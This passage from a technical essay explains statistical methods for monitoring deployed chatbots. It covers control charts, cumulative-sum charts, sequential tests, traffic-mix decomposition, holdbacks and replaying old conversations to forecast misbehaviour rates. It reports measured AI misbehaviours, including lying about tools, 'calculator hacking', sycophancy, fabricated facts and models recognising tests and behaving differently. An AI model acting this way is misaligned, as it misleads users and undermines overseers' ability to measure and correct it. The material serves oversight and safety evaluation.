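If a chatbot lies about tools in an average of 30 per 100,000 answers, and 260,000 answers are graded each week, sampling noise alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of 3.4 and limits of about 20 and 40. If the rate actually varies twice as much, the limits become about 10 and 50, and a single week at 45 is no longer alarming.

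Grading more answers hardly helps at that point. Four times as many would lower the weekly standard deviation only from 6.8 to about 6.1, because most of the variation comes from real differences between weeks rather than from sampling error.

Limits based on past variation also have a weakness, because any change during the baseline period counts as normal variation. If the developer changed the system prompt three times during those weeks, the limits will be wide enough to hide a fourth change of the same size. Leaving out weeks with known changes makes sense, but few weeks may remain. The sample for GPT-5.1 covers only four weeks, and the one for GPT-5.2 begins two days later. A developer that replaces its models this often has to combine the week-to-week differences from several models.

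### Cumulative-sum charts

A control chart judges each week separately, so it can miss a modest rise that persists. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive periods:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this period's score)

The score is positive when the results look more like the bad rate the company wants to detect, and negative when they look more like the normal rate. For weekly rates that vary by about the same amount each week, a simple score is the week's rate minus the midpoint of the normal and bad rates. Suppose the normal rate is 30 per 100,000, the company wants to detect a rise to 40, and the chart signals when the total reaches 25. The midpoint is then 35.

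| Week | Rate per 100,000 | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | +7 | 7 |
| 4 | 38 | +3 | 10 |
| 5 | 44 | +9 | 19 |
| 6 | 33 | −2 | 17 |
| 7 | 45 | +10 | 27 (signal) |

No single week comes near the upper control limit of 50, but the chart signals in week 7. The running total never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't hide a later decline.

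Every such chart eventually signals by chance. Designers therefore describe a chart by its average run length, the average number of observations before it signals. This should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has, but a higher threshold lengthens it in both cases.

### Risk adjustment for hospital deaths

An ordinary cumulative-sum chart can also signal because the mix of cases changed. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved this problem for heart surgery. They used data on 6,994 operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998, in which 6.6% of patients died within 30 days of surgery. From the first two years of data, they built a model that estimated each patient's pre-operative risk of death, which ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

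Each patient's score then depends on the predicted risk p and on R, the increase in the odds of death that the chart should detect:

score after a death = log[R / (1 − p + R × p)]

score after survival = log[1 / (1 − p + R × p)]

With R set to 2, which represents a doubling of the odds, the death of a patient in the lowest-risk group adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.024. For a much sicker patient, a death adds 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43. An unexpected death counts heavily against the surgeon, while saving a very sick patient counts strongly in the surgeon's favor.

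Without an adjustment for risk, the chart signalled that trainee surgeons were unusually good and that one experienced surgeon was unusually bad. Both signals disappeared once the scores were adjusted. The trainees had operated on easier cases, and when serious trouble arose, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on that surgeon's record. A chatbot that passes its riskiest requests to a fallback model can look better for the same reason.

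With the threshold that Steiner and colleagues chose, their chart gave a false alarm about every 9,600 patients, or roughly once in nine years at that centre. If the odds of death doubled, it signalled after 215 patients on average. A chart that added up observed minus expected deaths, with the same rate of false alarms, took 485.

According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, a system at Imperial College London has used cumulative-sum charts since 2007 to check 122 diagnoses and procedures every month at every non-specialist acute NHS hospital trust in England. Its alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which found severe failings in emergency care.

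For a chatbot, the predicted risk would be the baseline rate of bad answers for that kind of request. If 2% of answers to health questions and 0.25% of other answers are normally bad, a week with more health questions has a higher expected number of bad answers, and the chart adjusts for this. The prediction should use only information available before the model answers. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons could make themselves look better by overstating how ill their patients were, and a risk score that used the model's own replies would have a similar flaw.

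### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false alarm rate only if the team runs it once. A team that tests again every hour and acts on the first significant result is much more likely to raise a false alarm. Li simulated a common practice of this kind, which repeats a test on the most recent results every time a new one arrives. The repeated test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing ever changed.

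Tests that allow constant checking work like a series of bets. The company starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The odds are fair, so if the claim is true, the company can't expect to gain. A theorem by Jean Ville from 1939 then limits how often luck alone can make it rich:

chance that the money ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

With α at 5%, the company raises an alarm when the dollar it started betting with has grown to $20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% across all checks combined, so the company can check as often as it likes.

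Suppose the normal rate is 30 bad answers per 100,000 and the company bets that it has doubled. Each bad answer then doubles the money, and each good answer shrinks it by about 0.03%. At the normal rate, the company expects 6 bad answers in 20,000. If it finds 13, the bad answers multiply the starting dollar by 8,192 and the good ones divide the result by about 400, leaving just over $20, which is enough to set off the alarm.

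A fixed bet like this one loses money during quiet months and then takes a long time to recover. Li's method avoids much of this by adjusting each bet based on the results so far.

The company also has to bet against the right claim. The chatbot's rate will almost never stay at exactly 30 for long, so a test of that claim will, with enough data, eventually signal over a harmless fluctuation. Li's monitor tests whether quality has fallen by more than a set margin. Similarly, the company could bet against the claim that the chatbot's rate is no higher than 40, which would leave room for ordinary variation.

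### A thousand rates at once

A company that tracks 20 behaviours in 50 segments has 1,000 rates to check. If it tests each one weekly at the 5% level, it can expect about 50 false alarms a week when nothing has changed. The alarms may also arrive together, because a holiday or an outage shifts the rates in many segments at once.

The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then uses a 0.005% threshold, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the week below 5%. But each segment needs about three times as much data. Telling 30 from 45 per 100,000 takes about 800,000 graded answers per segment in each period. In the betting version, the dollar has to grow to $20,000 instead of $20, which in the example takes 23 bad answers instead of 13.

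*evalci* also offers a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of alarms that are false. It uses each test's p-value, the chance of seeing a change at least this large if nothing had really changed. The company sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest and chooses a tolerable share of false alarms, say 10%. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/1,000 × 10%, and raises alarms for the first k. If k is 12, it investigates 12 changes and can expect about one to be a false alarm.

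This suits a team that reviews a list every week, since one wasted investigation in ten is acceptable in that setting. The Bonferroni correction is better if every alarm interrupts a launch.

Either correction has to cover every test the company ran, including those with uninteresting results. Merging all the segments into one overall rate is a poor alternative because it can hide real changes. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's test questions, the overall score across seven aspects of alignment didn't move, although two of the seven shifted clearly. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two, because picking them after seeing the results could have made a chance shift look real. A company can likewise check each alarm on a fresh sample of conversations. If 50 alarms are false, a second test at the 5% level will remove all but two or three of them on average.

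Rare behaviours in small segments can produce a large share of the false alarms. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* tested methods that monitor hundreds of diseases at once. The rarest diseases had very low false-alarm rates, but there were so many of them that they produced more false alarms than any other group. Requiring a minimum count, such as five incidents, before a segment can trigger an alarm would remove many of these.

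Testing the whole system on data that contain no change is also useful. Kaplan compares two samples from the same model, where the difference should be zero. A company can randomly split one week's users into two halves and run all 1,000 tests between them. If far more than 5% are significant, the error bars are too narrow. This check can show that the error bars ignore clustering, but not that they ignore week-to-week variation, because both halves come from the same week.

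### The smallest detectable rate for a new failure

All these methods track behaviours that the company has already defined. For failures nobody has thought of, OpenAI runs an automated audit that searches conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind would have to be for the audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic to find it almost certainly. They made three assumptions:

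- The audit always notices a new kind of failure that appears at least ten times in the sample.
- There are at most ten new kinds.
- The chance of missing any sufficiently common kind should be at most 5%, so each of the ten gets 0.5%.

The threshold is then the rate θ at which a failure has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times among N sampled conversations:

P(fewer than 10 occurrences, given N and θ) = 0.05 / 10

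A count with an average of 20 falls below ten about 0.5% of the time, so the failure has to be common enough to appear 20 times on average. With 700,000 conversations, θ is 20/700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. This is nearly seven times the upper limit on the rate of a known behaviour when a sample of the same size contains no cases of it.

The audit found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's traffic, so under these assumptions any that existed was rarer than 2.9 per 100,000. A service that gives a billion answers a day could still produce more than 28,000 undetected failures daily.

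The first assumption is the weakest. The main evidence for it is that the method would have caught "calculator hacking", the only new failure OpenAI knows of from this period, but that behaviour was fairly common. If it took 30 examples for the audit to detect a subtler problem, the threshold would rise to about 6.6 per 100,000, and if the audit couldn't detect the problem at all, a larger sample wouldn't help.

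### False alarms and missed regressions

Any threshold is a trade-off between missing real changes and investigating false ones. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* found no method that avoided this. Methods with few false alarms missed most outbreaks, and those that caught most outbreaks raised so many alarms that they could overwhelm investigators. Xie describes the same trade-off in monitoring language models, between false alarms and delay in detection.

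The right balance depends on how much harm a delay would cause. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and a new system prompt doubles the rates of two behaviours that OpenAI tracks. At GPT-5.4's rates, a three-week delay would mean about 37,000 more answers that ask for needless confirmation and about 7,800 more that give unsafe help on self-harm. The unsafe answers are fewer but far more serious. A false alarm takes perhaps a few days of staff time in either case.

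| Behaviour | Reasonable rule | Response to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | One confirmed case | People investigate the same day |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | Cumulative-sum chart with a low threshold, accepting several false alarms a year | People read the flagged answers and grade a fresh sample |
| Lies about tools | Cumulative-sum chart with a false alarm every year or two | Fresh sample, then a search for the cause |
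| Needless requests for confirmation | Benjamini–Hochberg list | Monthly review |

The first row needs no statistical test, because by the time an increase was significant, more people would have gotten help with such a weapon.

The company should choose the thresholds before it sees the data, and tell the people who respond to alarms how many false ones to expect. If unsafe help with self-harm really gets worse once in a year and the chart also raises four false alarms that year, four out of five investigations will find nothing. Staff who weren't expecting that may conclude the chart is broken and start to ignore it.

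## Separating a change in users from a change in the model

Once a change is too large to be chance, the next step is to check whether the users changed. A company can calculate how much of the change comes from a shift in the mix of requests. It can also keep a random group of users on the old version of the model, or give old conversations to the new version and compare its answers with the old version's.

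### How quickly users change

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025 (OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*) and more than 1 billion users by August 2026 (OpenAI's *From asking to doing*, 2026). The mix of users also changed. Among users with typically masculine or feminine first names, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By June 2026, more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English (OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

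People also change what they ask for. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all messages in about a year. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a blog post about the study, notes that people who signed up later send a larger share of non-work messages, but that the differences are fairly small. Many existing users must therefore have changed their habits too. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks.

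What people use a model for can change within a few months. Anthropic (2026) found that between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on holiday, and more casual users were signing up. Programmers were also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which runs through the API. Personal questions can therefore become a larger share of one product's traffic just because programmers have moved to another.

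Usage also varies within a week. A June report by Anthropic (2026) puts personal use at around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

Published usage figures often leave out some products. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* excludes business accounts and Codex, so an outsider who sees technical requests decline in that series can't tell whether people stopped making them or took them to Codex.

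### Splitting a rise into mix and rate

Suppose a company counts how often its chatbot flatters people, and traffic consists of coding and personal advice.

| | Share of traffic, first month | Share, second month | Incidents per 100,000 answers, first month | Incidents, second month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| Personal advice | 20% | 40% | 200 | 220 |
| All traffic | 100% | 100% | 56 | 100 |

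The overall rate has risen by 44 incidents per 100,000 answers, or 79%. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a difference into two parts:

part from the mix = sum over segments of (change in share × average of the two rates)

part from the rates = sum over segments of (change in rate × average of the two shares)

Coding's share of traffic fell by 20 points, which removes 4 incidents at its rate of 20. Advice's share rose by 20 points, which adds 42 incidents at its average rate of 210. The change in traffic mix therefore accounts for 38 of the 44 extra incidents. The other 6 come from a change in the incident rate for advice, which rose by 20 at an average share of 30%. The rate for coding did not change.

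Using average rates and shares is a convention. If we use the first month's values instead, the change in mix accounts for 36 incidents and the change in rates for 4. The remaining 4 arise only because advice became more common and its incident rate also rose, and Kitagawa's formula splits them equally between mix and rates.

The part from the rates is usually less certain than the part from the mix. If the company grades 100,000 answers a month, it finds about 40 incidents among 20,000 advice answers in the first month and 88 among 40,000 in the second. The standard error is then about 4 for the part from the mix and about 13 for the part from the rates, so an estimate of 6 for the part from the rates is no evidence that the model got worse.

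Anthropic did this kind of calculation in its June report. Its researchers rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat and Cowork products. About a third of the gap came from a different mix of outputs, and the rest came from people delegating more when they asked for the same kind of output. For blog posts, for example, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

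The larger part of that gap comes from different rates within segments, but much of that part reflects how people work, so it can't all be attributed to the model. Anthropic also checked whether the gap arose because the products used different models. Among conversations with Sonnet alone, it was still 0.26 points.

We can use the same arithmetic to test a proposed explanation. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships, and the overall figures imply about 7% for other topics. One suggested reason is that people push back more often when they discuss relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with 15% elsewhere. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If pushback adds nine percentage points to the sycophancy rate, having it in an extra 6% of conversations raises the overall rate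 by about half a point. More frequent pushback therefore explains very little of the gap, unless pushback has a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships.

### When the split misleads

The result depends on the choice of segments, which help only if they separate requests with different rates of the behaviour. Suppose the company had divided traffic by device, and the proportions of coding and advice were the same on phones as on computers. The rate would have risen from 56 to 100 on both, and the formula would have attributed all 44 additional incidents to changes in the rates.

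The mix of topics within a segment can change even when the segment is well chosen. In Anthropic's guidance study, 12% of the conversations were about relationships. If that share doubled and Claude behaved the same way on each topic, the sycophancy rate across all guidance conversations would rise from 9% to about 11%. A company that grouped them all into one "personal advice" segment would think the model had become more sycophantic. The rise from 200 to 220 in the example could have the same cause.

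Narrower topics don't fully solve this, because people differ in how they handle the same task. In its March report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced group's conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as rated by Claude. Comparing people within the same narrow task reduced the gap to about 3 points, and adding controls such as the model and the country put it at about 4. Practice may explain the gap, or the people who stayed may have been better at using Claude from the start. Either way, an influx of new users would probably lower the success rate within each task even if the model didn't change.

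The hardest case is when users change because the model did. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%. Kitagawa's formula would count that as a change in the mix, although a product release probably caused much of it. If people bring more personal problems to a chatbot because its new version is warmer, the release caused some of the 38 incidents too.

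The timing of a change can help identify its cause. If the share of conversations seeking advice was already growing by two percentage points a week before the release and continued at that pace, the release probably didn't cause the growth. A jump on release day is stronger evidence that the model changed, though news coverage of the release could also bring in new users.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

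OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into a mostly harmless habit. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even bigger with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI then found that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Users could choose a personality, which changed the system prompt, and the "Nerdy" prompt told the model to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness.

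| | Share of responses | Share of "goblin" mentions | Mentions relative to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2.5% | 66.7% | 26.7 |
| Everything else | 97.5% | 33.3% | 0.34 |

Responses from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. If Nerdy's former users then saw goblins as rarely as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds without any change in the model's weights.

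GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet the words became more common again. Comparing totals could easily have hidden this increase. Suppose the total was 100 before Nerdy was retired, and GPT-5.5 doubled the rate among everyone else. The new total would be about 68, so the problem would seem to have shrunk even though nearly all users were seeing goblins mentioned twice as often.

The difference between personalities also didn't prove that Nerdy was the cause, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more about fantasy games. OpenAI found better evidence in its training runs, where it could compare answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. As mentions rose during training with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without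 it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

The segment showed where to look, but removing the personality couldn't remove the tendency, because it was in the weights. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. For Codex, it added a prompt instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

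Mentions of goblins are also much easier to count than flattery or dishonesty, because a text search finds them. Even so, somebody had to read the results to find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Keeping some users on the old version

Decomposition works with whatever records exist. A company that plans ahead can instead run an experiment called a holdback. When it releases a new version, it keeps a random sample of accounts, say 5%, on the old version for a few weeks. Both groups experience the same holidays, exams and news, so these can't explain a difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce.

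In the example, 40% of the second month's traffic is advice. The old version would produce 20 incidents per 100,000 coding answers and 200 per 100,000 advice answers, which is 92 per 100,000 for that month's traffic. The new version produces 100. The release adds 8 incidents per 100,000, and the other 36 in the increase would have happened without it. Kitagawa's formula assigned only 6 to the change in rates because it used the average share of advice over both months.

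Assignment to models has to be random, because people who choose their own model choose different ones for different work. In Anthropic's March report, paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. If models flatter students more often than programmers, Opus will look less sycophantic than Sonnet even if the two would treat each person the same way. A release that goes to volunteers or paying customers first has the same problem.

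It's also better to assign whole accounts to a model version than single conversations. A person who alternates between versions carries habits and stored memories from one to the other, which makes the versions look more alike than they are.

Detecting a small difference requires grading many answers. Distinguishing 92 incidents per 100,000 from 100 per 100,000, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 2.3 million graded answers in each group. Detecting a doubling from 92 takes about 26,000 in each group. Grading only advice answers would reduce the 2.3 million to about 820,000, but the new version may also change who asks for advice, so it's safer to define the segments by what people asked before the experiment began.

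If a release changes both the weights and the surrounding software, such as the system prompt, a simple holdback can't show which change caused a difference in behavior. Separating them requires a third group that gets the old weights with the new system prompt, or the new weights with the old one. All groups need the same safety filters, unless the filters are part of what the company wants to test.

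The difference between the groups includes the effects of users adapting to the model. After a month with a more flattering model, users may ask it for more reassurance, and dissatisfied users may leave. These are real effects of the release, but they don't mean the model treats the same request differently. Comparing users' first conversations after the switch removes most of the adaptation. Counting incidents per assigned account, including inactive accounts, shows whether the rate changed because people left.

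The groups can also influence each other. If someone on the new version finds a way around its refusals and posts it online, people on the old version will try it too.

A holdback also measures only the effect of a single update. If each of five updates makes a model slightly more flattering, each change may be too small for its experiment to detect. GPT-4o's flattery in spring 2025 built up over more than one update. Keeping a small group of users on a much older version for a year would reveal a slow change, but those users would go without improvements and security fixes.

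### Replaying old conversations

A holdback begins only when real users get the new version, so some of them will encounter its faults. Replay can be done before the release. The company takes conversations with the old version, removes an answer from each, and has the new version write a replacement. Both versions respond to the same messages, so a change in users can't explain a difference between their answers.

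With replay, the company can fill in all four combinations in the example:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First month's conversations | 56 | 60 |
| Second month's conversations | 92 | 100 |

Only the conversations change down a column, and only the model changes across a row. The company observes 56 and 100 in real traffic. A holdback can supply the 92, and replay before the release can supply the 60. Kitagawa's two parts are averages of the differences in this table. The mix accounts for 38, the average of the column differences (36 and 40), and the rates account for 6, the average of the row differences (4 and 8). The company can use replay to estimate these figures without defining segments.

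The largest published test of replay is the study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, from June 2026. It used the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations described earlier. The procedure had four steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from the old model's conversations, and delete everything after each one.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, then have an AI grader count each known kind. The resulting rates are the forecast.
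4. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The model was in use by then, but the team did not look at the outcomes until the next day.

### How good the forecasts were

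Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods, one of which was OpenAI's set of difficult prompts covering nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three model changes, the rate of one of these kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

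Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts were on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer and the prompts therefore predicted no direction. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so accuracy across all 27 changes also matters. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 20 of them and the difficult prompts for 16.

The other method used the previous model's rate as the forecast, assuming that nothing changes. This was much harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. When behaviour barely changes, the old rate is an excellent forecast and replay adds errors of its own, but a method that always predicts no change can't provide any warning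 of drift.

According to OpenAI, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though some were much worse. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
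| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay did best on lies about tools, correctly forecasting that they would triple. In the last three rows, it forecast a fall, but the rate rose. For calculator hacking, its forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

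Replay was better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting how often it would occur. Replay would have found the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people had different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation didn't match the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations.

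| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | The simulation |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 replayed on its own | The conversations |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Both |

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, that means the simulation alone was off by a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the answers with different software than ChatGPT uses, which they have since corrected.

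The second comparison is the most useful for separating users from the model, because only the conversations differ. It suggests that the change in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 altered no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. A 2.5-fold change is small next to a 21-fold miss, but it would look like a serious regression on a dashboard. Part of the change also comes from the model, since GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own earlier answers.

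Any company that uses replay should also check that a model replayed on its own conversations reproduces its real rates. If it doesn't, the simulation is at fault. When comparing two versions, replaying both is safer than comparing a replayed new version with the old one's real traffic, because some faults in the simulation will affect both replays equally. A broken browser tool would still distort the comparison if only one version relies on the browser.

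The choice of conversations also matters. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, but they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better because rates vary so much during a single deployment.

Replay tests only one answer at a time. The user can't react to that answer, and the new version reads the old version's earlier answers as its own. Anthropic notes that Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so a sycophantic start makes a sycophantic continuation more likely. Replay can therefore make two versions look more similar than they would be in their own conversations. Williams and colleagues tried replaying several turns in early experiments and found that it didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

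### Whether the model can recognise a replay

Models can often detect that they are being tested, and some behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues therefore checked whether GPT-5.2 identifies replayed conversations as tests.

| | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked separately, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
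| The model reasons about how others oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Conventional tests often have obvious features, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

These results are encouraging, but similar percentages don't prove that a model can't tell a replay from live use. The first check was about whether a conversation was real or a test, not whether it was live or replayed. In a more direct check on coding work, OpenAI showed an AI model a real and a replayed continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one.

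That setting is also much harder to simulate. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' replies, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. The replayed continuation passed for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without any of these resources and in 49.5% with all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

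The replays used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in the replays as it had in real work, while GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often in most categories.

### Replay for outsiders

People outside the company can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a set of public chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final answer for 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these answers were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on replays of recent ChatGPT traffic. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more often in a given way, and they were right 63.9% of the time.

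*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Given WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations predate that behaviour. But the errors varied widely, with 95% of the forecasts falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools, as for the others. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

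Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for the behaviour of hiding uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because a model's doubts appear mainly in its reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. The researchers caution that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models, and that both rankings may partly reflect general quality rather than serious misalignment.

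Old conversations are less of a drawback for detecting a change between versions than for forecasting. An outsider can give each new version the same WildChat prompts, so any difference beyond chance must come from the model or the software around it. But most outsiders can reach a model only through its API, whereas Sheahan and Carroll tested OpenAI's models with the full safety software that ChatGPT uses. A sample of 100,000 conversations is also too small to track the rarer behaviours.

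## Testing whether the model itself changed, and whether its values did

A holdback or a replay can show that a new version responds differently to the same requests. This rules out a change in users as the cause, but the difference could still come from the weights or the software around them. Software changes are more frequent and easier to undo, so it makes sense to check them first, along with the logs the diagnosis relies on.

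### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. The complaints were about the quality of its work, not its values, but the case is a good lesson in tracing causes. Anthropic's April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributed the problems to three changes in the product.

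| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Claude forgot why it had done things and repeated itself |
| A line in the system prompt that limited the length of messages | April 16 to 20 | Coding got worse |

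None of these changes touched the weights, and customers who used the API had no such problems. Claude Code users had different experiences depending on the date and how they used the product. On April 1, someone who kept the default setting and returned to a session after a long break had two of the problems, while someone who had chosen high effort and worked without long breaks had neither. On April 12, none of the three changes was active. Across all users, the effects looked like a single broad, inconsistent decline.

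Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't easily tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Its tests and its employees' own use didn't reproduce the problems either. Each change had got through for a different reason:

- Tests of the lower default had shown slightly less intelligence, and Anthropic had accepted that in return for speed.
- The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week.
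- The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic discovered its effect only by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

The 3% drop also appeared when Anthropic tested the older Claude Opus 4.6 with the prompt that included the length limit. The limit arrived on April 16, the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, so anyone comparing the weeks before and after could easily have blamed the new weights.

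Tests of ordinary size run by outsiders would have missed a drop like that. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that runs 50 coding tasks through Claude Code every day. With 50 tasks, a change has to reach about 14 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Over the four days that the length limit was in place, the tracker would have run 200 tasks, enough to detect a drop of about 7 points.

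Users also complained that they were reaching their usage limits faster, which pointed to the software rather than the model's weights. Anthropic believes the bug caused the faster usage too, because deleting reasoning prevented the system from reusing stored input. New weights could make a model forgetful, but they wouldn't normally stop the system from reusing stored input.

### Laurenzo's analysis and Anthropic's reply

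The most detailed public evidence before the postmortem came from a customer. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the sessions contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from a "research-first" to an "edit-first" style between late February and early March, reading less before changing code and making more mistakes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

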